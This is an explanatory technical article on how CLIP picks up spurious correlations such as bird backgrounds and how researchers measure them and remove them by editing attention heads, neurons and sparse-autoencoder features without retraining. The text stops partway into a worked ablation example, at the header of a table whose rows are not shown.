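# Finding and removing spurious correlations in CLIP by editing its internal features, without retraining

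## How CLIP comes to use shortcuts, and how its image encoder divides into parts

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a family of neural networks that match images with text. OpenAI introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), after training it on 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP can classify images given only the names of the classes, without labelled example images. Larger systems also use CLIP as a component. For example, LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about pictures, gets its visual input from CLIP's image encoder.

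Like many other classifiers, CLIP often relies on spurious correlations, or shortcuts. A shortcut is a cue that tends to accompany a class without defining it, and that the model uses to predict the class. The standard example is water behind a bird. Most photographs of ducks and gulls show water, so a model can do well by responding to the water, but it then fails on a duck in a field. The usual remedy is further training that gives more weight to the rare cases, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. Since 2023, researchers have tried to use less computation by looking for the parts of CLIP's image encoder that carry the cue and switching them off while the model runs.

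### Training on captions

CLIP has two encoders. The image encoder $M_{\text{image}}$ turns an image $I$ into a list of numbers, the image embedding. The text encoder $M_{\text{text}}$ turns a text $t$ into a list of the same length, so both land in one shared space. CLIP compares them by cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(I,t)=\frac{\langle M_{\text{image}}(I),\,M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}(I)\rVert\,\lVert M_{\text{text}}(t)\rVert}$$

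The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths.

Each training step takes a batch of $k$ images with their captions, computes all $k \times k$ similarities, and adjusts both encoders so that the $k$ matching pairs score higher and the mismatched pairs score lower. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left[\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(I_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{\text{sim}(I_i,t_j)/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(I_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{\text{sim}(I_j,t_i)/\tau}}\right]$$

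The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption for image $i$, and the second is the probability it assigns to the right image for caption $i$. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that sets how strongly small differences in similarity affect these probabilities. This training is called "contrastive" because the other captions in the batch serve as the wrong answers. OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs.

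Classification needs nothing more than this. The user puts each class name into a template such as "a photo of a {class}", encodes the resulting texts $t_1, t_2, \ldots$, and picks the class whose text lies closest to the image:

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{y}\ \text{sim}(I,t_y)$$

This is zero-shot classification: the model has had no training on the task itself.

CLIP's training loss doesn't specify which part of an image the caption describes. *SAGE* (2025), a paper on choosing better prompts, gives the example of a web photograph that shows a landbird in front of trees and is captioned "a photo of a landbird". After many such pairs, the text embedding of that caption may be as close to images of land backgrounds as to the features of the bird. A waterbird photographed on land would then match the landbird caption.

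The loss would correct this if batches often contained the exceptions. For example, a model that relies on the background would tend to match a photo of a waterbird on land to a landbird caption in the same batch, which would raise the loss. But such rare combinations seldom appear in the same batch, and *SuperCLIP* (2025) argues that contrastive training can hardly learn them without extremely large batches. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024) similarly argues that CLIP may have trouble telling apart objects that commonly appear together, because the contrastive objective gives too little supervision to separate them. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) lists pairings of object and background, such as zebras with grassland and sharks with water, among the dominant sources of spurious correlations in models of this type.

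This argument from the form of the training objective is plausible, but it doesn't measure how strong any particular shortcut will be. Shortcuts are also not CLIP's only weakness, and not always its worst. *From What to How* (2025) searched several CLIP models for internal components that contribute unexpectedly strongly to a class, and found over 220 failure cases. Some came from spurious visual cues, and others from ambiguous class names ("crane" the bird and "crane" the machine), compound names such as "Egyptian cat", or writing inside the picture. CLIP withstood spurious cues better than ordinary linear classifiers did, but it did much worse on ambiguous names and on writing.

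### Groups and worst-group accuracy

To measure a shortcut, one needs images in which the cue and the class come apart. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset for this purpose by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of landscapes. Each image has a class $y$ (waterbird or landbird) and a spurious attribute $a$ (water or land in the background). A group is the set of all images that share one class and one value of the attribute, so Waterbirds has four. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst:

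$$\text{Acc}_{\text{worst}}=\min_{(y,a)}\ \text{Acc}(y,a)$$

*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) gives the four accuracies for one of OpenAI's CLIP models:

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbirds | 90.5% | 99.1% |

The unweighted mean of the four group accuracies is 87.0%. The worst-group accuracy is 70.1%, for waterbirds on land. Accuracy is 18.2 points lower for waterbirds on land than on water, and 8.6 points lower for landbirds on water than on land.

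Average accuracy can almost completely hide a model's reliance on a cue when the cue works for most of the data. A standard image network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on its worst group. The smallest group had only 56 of the 4,795 training images, and *Just Train Twice* (2021) reports that 95% of the training birds in each class appear on the matching background. The network learned its shortcut from this imbalance. Zero-shot CLIP is not trained on Waterbirds, so the gap between its average and worst-group accuracy comes from the images and captions used in pre-training.

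*Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes groups where the cue points to the right class, such as waterbirds on water, from groups where it points to the wrong one, such as waterbirds on land. This distinction helps in finding the parts of the model responsible for the shortcut. When the cue is helpful, the parts that respond to the bird and the parts that respond to the background favor the same class, so the model's answer doesn't show which of them produced it. When the image shows a waterbird on land, they favor different classes.

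### Inside the image encoder

OpenAI and others have released CLIP with several image encoders, or backbones. The editing work focuses on those that use a vision transformer, a design that *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted from language models.

1. The encoder cuts the image into square patches. The backbone ViT-B/32 ("B" for Base) uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels, which makes 49 patches for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. ViT-L/14 ("L" for Large) uses patches of 14 by 14 pixels and gets 256.
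2. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the encoder adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. The result is a token. One further token, the class token, joins the sequence. It starts out identical for every image and collects information as it goes.
3. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block followed by an MLP block (a multilayer perceptron, which is a small ordinary neural network).
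4. After the last layer the encoder keeps only the class token and multiplies it by a projection matrix $P$. The product is the image embedding.

An attention block moves information between tokens, using several attention heads that work in parallel. For the class token, each head computes one weight per token, and these weights add up to 1. The head then applies its own linear map to every token and takes the weighted sum of the results. The MLP block transforms each token separately, with a linear map to a longer list of numbers, a nonlinear function on each of those numbers, and a linear map back. The numbers in the middle are the neurons. Because only attention blocks move information between tokens, anything in the picture that affects the final answer must reach the class token through an attention head.

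| | Layers | Length of a token | Heads per layer | Neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 12 | 768 | 12 | 3,072 |
| ViT-Large | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 4,096 |

ViT-Base thus has 144 heads and almost 37,000 neurons, and ViT-Large has 384 heads and about 98,000 neurons.

The editing methods are possible because each block adds its output to the tokens instead of replacing them. Interpretability researchers call the running total, which each block takes as input, the residual stream.

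### The image embedding as a sum

Write $z^l$ for the class token after layer $l$, $a^l$ for what the attention block of that layer adds to it, and $m^l$ for what the MLP block adds. Then

$$z^l=z^{l-1}+a^l+m^l$$

The same equation holds for $z^{l-1}$, for $z^{l-2}$ and so on down to the initial class token $z^0$. Substituting each into the next gives, for a model with $L$ layers,

$$z^L=z^0+\sum_{l=1}^{L}a^l+\sum_{l=1}^{L}m^l$$

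The output of an attention block is itself a sum over its $H$ heads. If $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the weight that head $h$ of layer $l$ gives to token $i$, and $W^{l,h}$ is the head's linear map, the head adds

$$a^{l,h}=\sum_{i}\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W^{l,h}z_i^{l-1}$$

The projection $P$ is linear too, so it applies to each term separately:

$$M_{\text{image}}(I)=Pz^0+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}Pa^{l,h}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}Pm^l$$

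Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) worked out this decomposition for CLIP in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, and most later editing methods build on it. Each term is the direct contribution of one unit and is a vector in the space that images and texts share, so one can compare a single head's contribution with a sentence just as one would compare a whole image.

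The derivation leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales a token to a standard mean and spread. The normalisation in front of each block doesn't affect the derivation, because it changes only the block's input, and the block's output is still added as before. Many versions of CLIP also normalise just before $P$, and the derivation has to account for this step. Gandelsman and colleagues record the mean and standard deviation for each image as the model runs. With these fixed, the normalisation is only a scaling and a shift, so they fold the scaling into $P$ and spread the shift evenly over the attention terms. The sum is then exact for the image as the model processed it. But the standard deviation depends on all the terms together, so removing a unit and recomputing the normalisation would slightly change the scale of everything else.

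The class score splits in the same way. Let $c_u$ be the contribution of unit $u$, and let $\hat{t}_y$ be the text embedding of class $y$ scaled to length 1. Then

$$\text{sim}(I,t_y)=\frac{1}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}(I)\rVert}\sum_{u}\langle c_u,\hat{t}_y\rangle$$

The factor in front is the same for every class and cannot change which one wins. For two classes, the decision rests on the sign of a sum with one small score per unit:

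$$\sum_u s_u,\qquad s_u=\langle c_u,\ \hat{t}_{\text{waterbird}}-\hat{t}_{\text{landbird}}\rangle$$

Yeo and colleagues score every head by its contribution to one class minus its contribution to the rival class. In an example with invented numbers, CLIP classifies a photo of a waterbird on land, and positive scores favor "waterbird". Heads that respond to the bird's shape contribute +0.03, heads that respond to the background contribute −0.05, and everything else contributes +0.01. The total is −0.01, so CLIP classifies the image as "landbird". Setting the background heads to zero and leaving the rest unchanged raises the total to +0.04, which gives the right answer.

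Only a few of the terms matter much. In OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct contributions of all the MLP blocks with their averages over ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.25% to 74.12% for ViT-L/14, and from 70.22% to 67.04% for the smaller ViT-B/16. Doing the same to all attention layers except the last four did not change accuracy significantly. In ViT-L/14 those four layers have 64 heads, few enough for a person to examine one by one.

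A unit with a small direct contribution can still be important. The sum attributes a contribution to whichever block writes it to the class token last, and late heads can only pass on what earlier layers have put into the tokens. If an early layer detects water and a late head carries the result to the class token, the sum attributes the whole contribution to the head.

### Why single neurons make poor targets

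Individual neurons in CLIP rarely represent a single concept, which makes them less suited to editing than their small size and large number suggest. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) traced each neuron's influence through the later attention heads to the output, because its direct contribution is negligible. For a given neuron, this influence was significant on fewer than 2% of images and lay roughly along a single direction in the shared image-text space. They then expressed that direction as a combination of a few text embeddings. One neuron in ViT-B/32 combined stretch limousines, pinstriped suits and the neck folds of a Bullmastiff, and others combined concepts such as ships and cars. They also generated images containing concepts that shared neurons with an incorrect class, and CLIP misclassified these images at a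 significant rate.

A neuron of this kind is polysemantic, so removing one concept by turning the neuron off also damages the other concepts it encodes. Switching it off may not even remove the intended concept, because many other neurons also encode that concept and can make up for the loss.

The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated in very small networks that this is possible if each feature is rarely present. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a minimal example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two features $f_1$ and $f_2$, each either 0 or 1, share the single number $h=f_1-f_2$. If we interpret a positive $h$ as the first feature and a negative $h$ as the second, we make a mistake only when both are present. If each occurs independently in 1% of images,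 that happens once in 10,000 images.

Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron responds to several features. Two features can also lie along perpendicular directions that happen to run at 45° to the neurons' axes. Each neuron then responds to both features, even though the space has enough dimensions to keep them separate. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes in a trained model. Under either explanation, a direction in activation space, which may involve many neurons, is a better unit to edit than a single neuron.

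### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that searches for such directions. It takes an activation vector $v$ of length $d$ from some point in CLIP and rewrites it as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) sets out the standard form. The encoder computes feature activations $f$, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

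$$f=\text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(v-b)\right),\qquad \hat{v}=W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}f+b$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero, and $b$ is a learned offset. The list $f$ is usually several times longer than $v$, and the ratio of the two lengths is the expansion factor. Each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction $n_j$ in the original space, so that

$$v=b+\sum_j f_j\,n_j+\text{error}$$

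Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(v)=\lVert v-\hat{v}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, adds up the sizes of all feature activations. A feature therefore has to improve the reconstruction enough to offset the penalty for being active, so most features stay at zero on most inputs. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The TopK variant drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest activations.

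The features active at once are a small share of an SAE's dictionary, but there can still be hundreds of them. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on every layer of ViT-B/32 and found between 300 and 700 active features on a typical patch token, compared with 20 to 50 for SAEs on the language model GPT-2. With an expansion factor of 64, the dictionary has 49,152 features, so about 1% of them are active at once.

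SAE features tend to be cleaner than the raw activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* scores a unit by how similar the images that activate it are to one another. In ViT-L/14, the best coordinate of CLIP's raw activations scored 0.01 at every layer tested. The SAEs scored far higher, even with no more features than the layer has coordinates. The best feature of a BatchTopK SAE, a version of the TopK variant, scored between 0.57 and 0.73 depending on the layer. The best feature of a Matryoshka SAE, which learns to rebuild the activations from nested parts of its dictionary as well as from the whole, scored between 0.83 and 0.86 at layers 11, 17 and 22. Larger dictionaries mostly scored higher. People shown two sets of images and asked which was more uniform agreed with the score 79% of the time. Some of the gap between SAE features and raw coordinates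 probably comes from the score itself, which weights every image by its activation. A raw coordinate is rarely near the bottom of its range, so nearly all images count towards its score.

Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. An SAE can also split one feature of the network into several. So even if the images that activate a feature labelled "water background" consistently show water, that is weak evidence that CLIP uses the feature to tell birds apart. Switching the feature off and checking whether the predictions change is a much better test.

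### What "without retraining" covers

In this literature, "without retraining" means that CLIP's own weights receive no gradient updates, which are changes computed to reduce a loss. The methods can still involve a good deal of other work.

Some methods train an extra network while CLIP stays frozen. Joseph and colleagues train SAEs by gradient descent on CLIP's activations, using ImageNet for general use, and also Waterbirds and the face dataset CelebA to get features that suit those tasks. Other methods train nothing and rely on people or labels to choose the units. In the 2023 work of Gandelsman and colleagues, a person reads text descriptions of the heads and marks the ones related to location. Yeo and colleagues use images with known classes and backgrounds to select heads automatically, and they also test a version that replaces the background labels with CLIP's own zero-shot predictions.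 A few methods change some of CLIP's weights by direct calculation instead of training, for example by permanently setting the output of a head to zero.

Papers also use the term "zero-shot" loosely. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) keeps both encoders frozen and describes its setting as zero-shot, but its main version uses sample images from each group, taken from the training or validation data. A method that uses labelled images of waterbirds on land has information that plain CLIP lacks, so part of any improvement may come from those labels.

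## Measuring the shortcut before changing anything

CLIP can detect water in a photograph, but that doesn't show that it uses the water to name the bird. For that, one has to find out whether its answer about the bird depends on the background. One way is to compare images of the same class that differ in the cue. For class $y$, the cost of a misleading cue is

$$\Delta_y=\text{Acc}(y,a_{\text{matching}})-\text{Acc}(y,a_{\text{mismatched}})$$

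The other way to measure the shortcut is to alter the cue in an image and leave everything else unchanged. This avoids a problem with comparing groups of images, which may also differ in pose, distance or lighting. But comparing groups requires only labels, while altering an image can produce one unlike any that CLIP was trained on.

### The benchmarks

Waterbirds suits both tests because each of its images combines a bird from one photograph with a background from another. The birds come from the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset, and the backgrounds come from Places, a collection of scenes. The land backgrounds are forests and bamboo forests, and the water backgrounds are oceans and lakes. The dataset also includes a mask marking each bird's pixels.

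| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 642 |
| Both matching groups together | 4,555 | 2,897 |

In the test set, unlike the training set, half of the images have a mismatched background, so the background gives no information about the class. Landbirds make up 78% of the test images, so a program that always answered "landbird" would get 78% average accuracy and 0% on its worst group. Several of the zero-shot averages reported below are lower than 78%.

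CelebA contains celebrity photographs labeled with many attributes. In the usual task, the model decides whether a person is blond, and gender is the spurious attribute. Blond men are the rare group, with 180 images in the test set.

Both of these datasets have two classes, while CounterAnimal has 45 animal classes from ImageNet and uses real photographs rather than composites. Yeo and colleagues describe an easy set of 7,408 images showing animals in common surroundings, such as polar bears on snow, and a hard set of 5,926 images showing them in unusual ones, such as polar bears on grass. The model chooses among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The difference in accuracy between the two sets measures how much the model relies on the background, provided the hard photographs are not harder for some other reason.

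GenderBias-VL replaces the background with gender. It contains generated images of working adults in 177 occupations, with men and women in each. Yeo and colleagues pair every occupation with one that is stereotypically held by the other gender, such as pilot with flight attendant. They measure bias as the average difference in accuracy between the genders over the set of occupations $O$:

$$\text{Bias}=\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{o\in O}\left|\text{Acc}(o\mid\text{male})-\text{Acc}(o\mid\text{female})\right|$$

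For zero-shot ViT-L/14, the bias was 12.9 points across all the occupations tested and 54.7 points across the ten worst. Selection accounts for part of the second figure, because Yeo and colleagues picked the ten occupations by their zero-shot gaps, and with about 17 images per occupation and gender, some gaps will be large by chance. Still, male-dominated occupations such as lawyer and chief executive had the larger gaps, and CLIP recognised male lawyers much more often than female ones.

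*Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju, 2026) adds three more benchmarks. Two of them are ISIC, which contains photographs of skin lesions, and a COVID-19 set of chest X-rays. In one heatmap, the model's attention falls on an artefact next to a lesion, and in another it falls on a medical device instead of signs of pneumonia. The results on these two sets don't carry over directly to ordinary CLIP because they come from BiomedCLIP, a CLIP-type model trained on biomedical images and captions. Zero-shot worst-group accuracy was 42.2% on ISIC and 44.8% on COVID-19. The published COVID-19 figures are consistent with a worst group of 29 images, in which one image would change the accuracy by 3.4 points.

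FMOW (Functional Map of the World) contains satellite images in 62 classes, and its five spurious attributes are regions of the world. Images are grouped by region alone, not by class and region together. Zero-shot CLIP's accuracy was 26.0% on average and 18.1% in the worst region. Some of this gap may come from the mix of classes in each region, since CLIP would do worse in a region with many hard classes even if it used no regional cues.

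### Taking the background away

The most direct test of the Waterbirds shortcut is to erase the background. In *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations*, Dai and Joshi (2024) used the dataset's masks to remove everything but the bird. They classified the original and masked images with the same two prompts, "a photo of a landbird" and "a photo of a waterbird", and repeated the comparison on three CLIP architectures.

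Accuracy rose in both mismatched groups, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. It fell for waterbirds on water on all three architectures and changed relatively little for landbirds on land. The rise in both mismatched groups is the strongest part of this evidence. If erasing the background had only made CLIP favor one class, for example because a bird on an empty field looks more like a landbird, accuracy would have risen in one of these groups and fallen in the other.

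The fall for waterbirds on water may have occurred because CLIP lost a cue that was helping it, which is how Dai and Joshi interpret the result, or because the cut-out images are harder to recognise. The small change for landbirds on land counts somewhat against the second explanation, because those images were treated the same way.

Dai and Joshi also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes CLIP's image embedding as its input. With a vision transformer backbone, the probe's worst-group accuracy was 72.3% on the original images and 91.1% with the background removed, while its average accuracy barely changed (97.8% and 97.7%). The embedding therefore contains enough information about the bird to tell the classes apart in every group, but the background interferes with using it. Editing out a cue can only help if the embedding also contains the features that define the class.

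Dai and Joshi ran a similar check on 29 CelebA attributes that are unevenly distributed between men and women. They trained a linear layer on the embeddings and gave extra weight to the rare groups. Worst-group accuracy was above 75% for more than 25 of the 29 attributes.

Part of the shortcut comes from the text prompts. Dai and Joshi collected 800 to 1,000 images for each of several animals and landscapes, none containing the object named in the prompt it was compared with. The prompt "a photo of a camel" was more similar to images of deserts without camels than to images of pastures without cows, and "a photo of a cow" showed the reverse. They found the same pattern for polar bears with glaciers and pandas with bamboo forests, but not for dogs with forests or deserts. Editing the image encoder doesn't change these associations in the text embeddings, so it can only remove the part of the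 image embedding that matches them.

### Why the starting accuracy differs between papers

Papers on editing CLIP usually report how much worst-group accuracy improves over unedited CLIP, but they report different accuracies for unedited CLIP itself. For ViT-L/14, Yalavarthi and colleagues report the lowest figure in the table, and *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026), a study of directions inside attention heads, reports the highest.

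| Zero-shot CLIP on Waterbirds | Backbone | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yalavarthi and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 83.7% | 31.9% |
| Yeo and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 72.3% | 44.5% |
| Gentile and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Joseph and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 68.8% | 22.4% |
| Yalavarthi and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 68.5% | 41.4% |

The choice of checkpoint, meaning the particular set of trained weights, explains less of this variation than one might expect. All three ViT-L/14 results come from openly trained versions of CLIP. Yalavarthi and colleagues and Gentile and colleagues both describe their checkpoints as ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion image-text pairs, but their worst-group figures differ by 16 points.

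The data split doesn't seem to be the cause either. Yalavarthi and colleagues report all their results on the test set, Yeo and colleagues list the standard 5,794 test images, and Joseph and colleagues evaluate on a held-out test set.

That leaves the prompts as the most likely cause. Yeo and colleagues use "A photo of a [class]". Yalavarthi and colleagues take their Waterbirds prompts from earlier work and list only their CelebA prompts in the paper. Gentile and colleagues follow the experimental setup of the 2023 study by Gandelsman and colleagues.

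Yalavarthi and colleagues also provide direct evidence that prompts affect accuracy. Their GroupPrompt baseline keeps the weights and images the same but uses prompts that describe the groups as well as the classes. On ViT-L/14, this lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 10.4% and average accuracy from 83.7% to 56.1%. On ViT-B/32, it raised worst-group accuracy from 41.4% to 43.5%.

The classification rule shows how wording can have such a large effect. Let $e$ be an image embedding scaled to length 1, let $\mu$ be the average of these embeddings over the dataset, and let $d=\hat{t}_{\text{waterbird}}-\hat{t}_{\text{landbird}}$ be the difference between the two text embeddings. CLIP answers "waterbird" when

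$$\langle e,d\rangle=\langle\mu,d\rangle+\langle e-\mu,d\rangle>0$$

The first term is the same for every image and depends on the wording of the prompts. It acts as a threshold, with higher values favoring "waterbird" over "landbird". The second term depends on what the image shows, including its background. CLIP's image embeddings cluster in one region of the shared space, so $\mu$ is far from zero, and a small change in wording can shift the threshold noticeably.

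Lowering the threshold term raises accuracy on both landbird groups and reduces it on both waterbird groups, even if the background matters as much as before. Because most test images show landbirds, average accuracy can rise while accuracy on waterbirds on land falls. ViT-L/14 fits this pattern, with the highest average accuracy and the lowest worst-group accuracy of the three models in the results Yalavarthi and colleagues report.

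Arithmetic supports this explanation. An average accuracy of 83.72% means about 943 errors on the whole test set. A landbird group with 31.93% accuracy would alone contain 1,535 errors, so the worst group must be a waterbird group, presumably waterbirds on land. The 47.9% reported by Gentile and colleagues corresponds to 1,080 correct out of 2,255 landbirds, while no whole number out of 642 waterbirds rounds to it, so their worst group is probably landbirds on water. If so, CLIP mistakes most waterbirds on land for landbirds in one setup, and about half of the landbirds on water for waterbirds in the other.

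With ViT-B/32, the two papers again report the accuracy of different groups as worst-group accuracy. Their average accuracies are almost equal, but the worst-group figure from Joseph and colleagues fits 144 correct answers out of 642, while that from Yalavarthi and colleagues fits 933 out of 2,255. The checkpoint may also contribute to the difference here, because Yalavarthi and colleagues use OpenAI's weights, whereas Joseph and colleagues give only the architecture.

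Averages also need checking, because they can be weighted differently. For a CLIP model with a convolutional image encoder, Dai and Joshi report 92.89% accuracy on average and 36.14% on the worst group. If the average were taken over the test set, the model would have made 412 errors. If the worst group has 642 images, 410 of those errors would be in it, leaving only two among the other 5,152 images. Dai and Joshi much more likely weighted each group by its share of the training set, where waterbirds on land make up about 1% of the images. If so, their zero-shot average of 90.4% for the vision transformer isn't comparable with the averages in the table either.

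### The dispute over CelebA

Yeo and colleagues leave CelebA out of their evaluation because they find that zero-shot CLIP shows no significant gender bias on it. Yalavarthi and colleagues use it as one of their main benchmarks and report that their edit raises ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy from 73.4% to 85.2%.

In the zero-shot results of Yalavarthi and colleagues, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy on CelebA is 5.4 points for ViT-B/32 and 7.9 points for ViT-L/14. On Waterbirds, the gap for ViT-L/14 is 51.8 points. Editing CLIP's features raises worst-group accuracy on CelebA by 11.9 points, but it also raises average accuracy by 5.7 points, so part of the improvement comes from CLIP getting better at judging hair color in general.

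It is also unclear whether gender causes the original gap. The test set has 180 blond men, so accuracy on that group can be 73.33% or 73.89%, but not the reported 73.35%. The worst group for ViT-L/14 must therefore be another one. It could be women who aren't blond, since accuracy on that group would also drop if CLIP associated women with blond hair, but it could equally be a group that this association helps. The prompts complicate this further because they contrast "dark hair" with "blonde hair", while the dataset's second class is everyone who isn't blond, including people with grey or red hair.

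CelebA is known as a test of gender bias largely because of classifiers trained on it. Dai and Joshi trained a linear probe on CLIP's embeddings to recognise blond hair. Its accuracy was 94.8% on average and 47.2% on the worst group. The probe learned this severe shortcut from the imbalance in CelebA's training images. Zero-shot CLIP doesn't use CelebA's labels, so the result doesn't contradict Yeo and colleagues.

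Joseph and colleagues use CelebA to predict gender, with blond hair as the shortcut, whereas the usual task is to predict blond hair, with gender as the shortcut. Zero-shot ViT-B/32 reached 92.8% accuracy overall and 77.8% on the worst group, presumably blond men. These percentages fit a balanced test set of 720 images, with 180 in each group. On such a set, CLIP would have made 52 errors, 40 of them in the worst group. That concentration of errors is good evidence that CLIP uses hair color to predict gender, but it is no evidence about whether CLIP uses gender to predict hair color. Worst-group accuracies from the two tasks therefore shouldn't be ranked together.

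### What to record before editing

Two papers report worst-group accuracies of 31.9% and 47.9% for unedited CLIP on Waterbirds, a difference that would look like a clear success if an edit had produced it. A baseline copied from another paper is therefore not enough. The unedited and edited models need to be tested with the same prompts, checkpoint and test images, and preferably the same code.

An evaluation should record the accuracy and size of every group, and how the average weights them. With all four Waterbirds accuracies, one can calculate $\Delta_y$ for both classes and distinguish a change in how CLIP uses the background from a general shift toward one class. If an edit weakens the shortcut, $\Delta_y$ should shrink for both waterbirds and landbirds. If it mainly moves the threshold, accuracy will rise in both groups of one class and fall in both groups of the other.

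A write-up should include the full prompts. It should also identify the checkpoint's training data, because "ViT-L/14" is only the name of an architecture, and specify which images were used to choose the units and which to test the edit. Yeo and colleagues, for example, list 4,795 validation images for Waterbirds, 240 of them mismatched. Those counts match the standard training set, so Yeo and colleagues probably chose their attention heads on training images.

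Finally, one should record which labels and other data are available, since this decides which methods one can use and compare fairly. Joseph and colleagues need to know which training images show the spurious attribute, and they use a validation set to decide how many features to remove. Yalavarthi and colleagues need the names of the attributes, such as "male" and "female", and the embeddings of many unlabelled images from the dataset. Yeo and colleagues found that predicted labels worked as well as real ones on GenderBias-VL, where the three models they tested recognised gender with 99% accuracy.

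*Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* points out that two competing methods also need data. TIE, which shifts image embeddings away from the spurious attribute, calculates the size of the shift from the target dataset's training images. A variant of RoboShot, which projects unwanted concepts out of the embeddings, is described as label-free but uses a small labelled validation set as well as unlabelled training images.

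## What switching off a unit does to a prediction

CLIP's preference for one class over another is a sum with one term per unit, so the simplest edit deletes a term. Versions of this edit differ in what replaces the deleted term and in whether the change affects later layers.

### The operations

Let $c_u(I)$ be the direct contribution of unit $u$ to the embedding of image $I$. Zero ablation replaces it with a vector of zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over $M$ images:

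$$c_u(I)\leftarrow 0\qquad\text{or}\qquad c_u(I)\leftarrow \bar{c}_u=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}c_u(I_i)$$

After either edit, the unit contributes the same vector to every image, so it no longer helps to separate land from water. If $s_u$ is the unit's score for "waterbird" minus "landbird" and $\bar{s}_u$ is the average of that score, the edited totals are

$$\text{zero ablation: }\sum_{k\neq u}s_k\qquad\qquad\text{mean ablation: }\sum_{k\neq u}s_k+\bar{s}_u$$

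The totals after mean ablation and zero ablation differ by $\bar{s}_u$, which is the same for every image. Choosing between the two edits therefore only moves the threshold between the classes, as rewording the prompts does. Zero ablation needs no images, but unlike mean ablation, it shifts the average total.

Projection removes only part of a vector. For a vector $v$ and a direction $b$ of length 1, it subtracts the component of $v$ along $b$:

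$$v\leftarrow v-\lambda\langle v,b\rangle\, b$$

The strength $\lambda$ runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which removes the component completely. To remove several directions at once, one takes a matrix $Q$ whose columns have length 1, are perpendicular to one another and span the unwanted subspace:

$$v\leftarrow v-\lambda\, QQ^{\top}v$$

At full strength, the result is perpendicular to every removed direction. The vector $v$ can be one head's contribution or the final image embedding. A negative strength amplifies a component. Yeo and colleagues ablate some heads, then use $\lambda=-1$ to strengthen features of the bird in others.

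One can also edit a head's weights. Singular value decomposition writes the head's linear map as a sum of simple channels:

$$W^{l,h}=\sum_j \sigma_j\, w_j r_j^{\top}$$

Channel $j$ multiplies the input's component along the direction $r_j$ by the singular value $\sigma_j$ and writes the result along the direction $w_j$. Setting $\sigma_j=0$ switches the channel off. Because the directions $w_j$ are perpendicular, this has the same effect as fully projecting $w_j$ out of the head's output. Each head of ViT-L/14 has 64 channels, so the last four layers have 4,096. Gentile and colleagues switch off the channels they link to backgrounds and locations.

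For a sparse autoencoder, switching off feature $j$ means setting its activation $f_j$ to zero. If one then adds back the part of the activation vector that the SAE failed to reconstruct, the whole edit is

$$v\leftarrow v-f_j\,n_j$$

where $n_j$ is the feature's direction. Without that correction, the edit would also discard whatever the SAE had missed.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and a positive total again means "waterbird". The background head contributes −1.4 when the image shows land and −0.6 on average over the dataset.

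| | Bird heads | Background head | Everything else | Unedited | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
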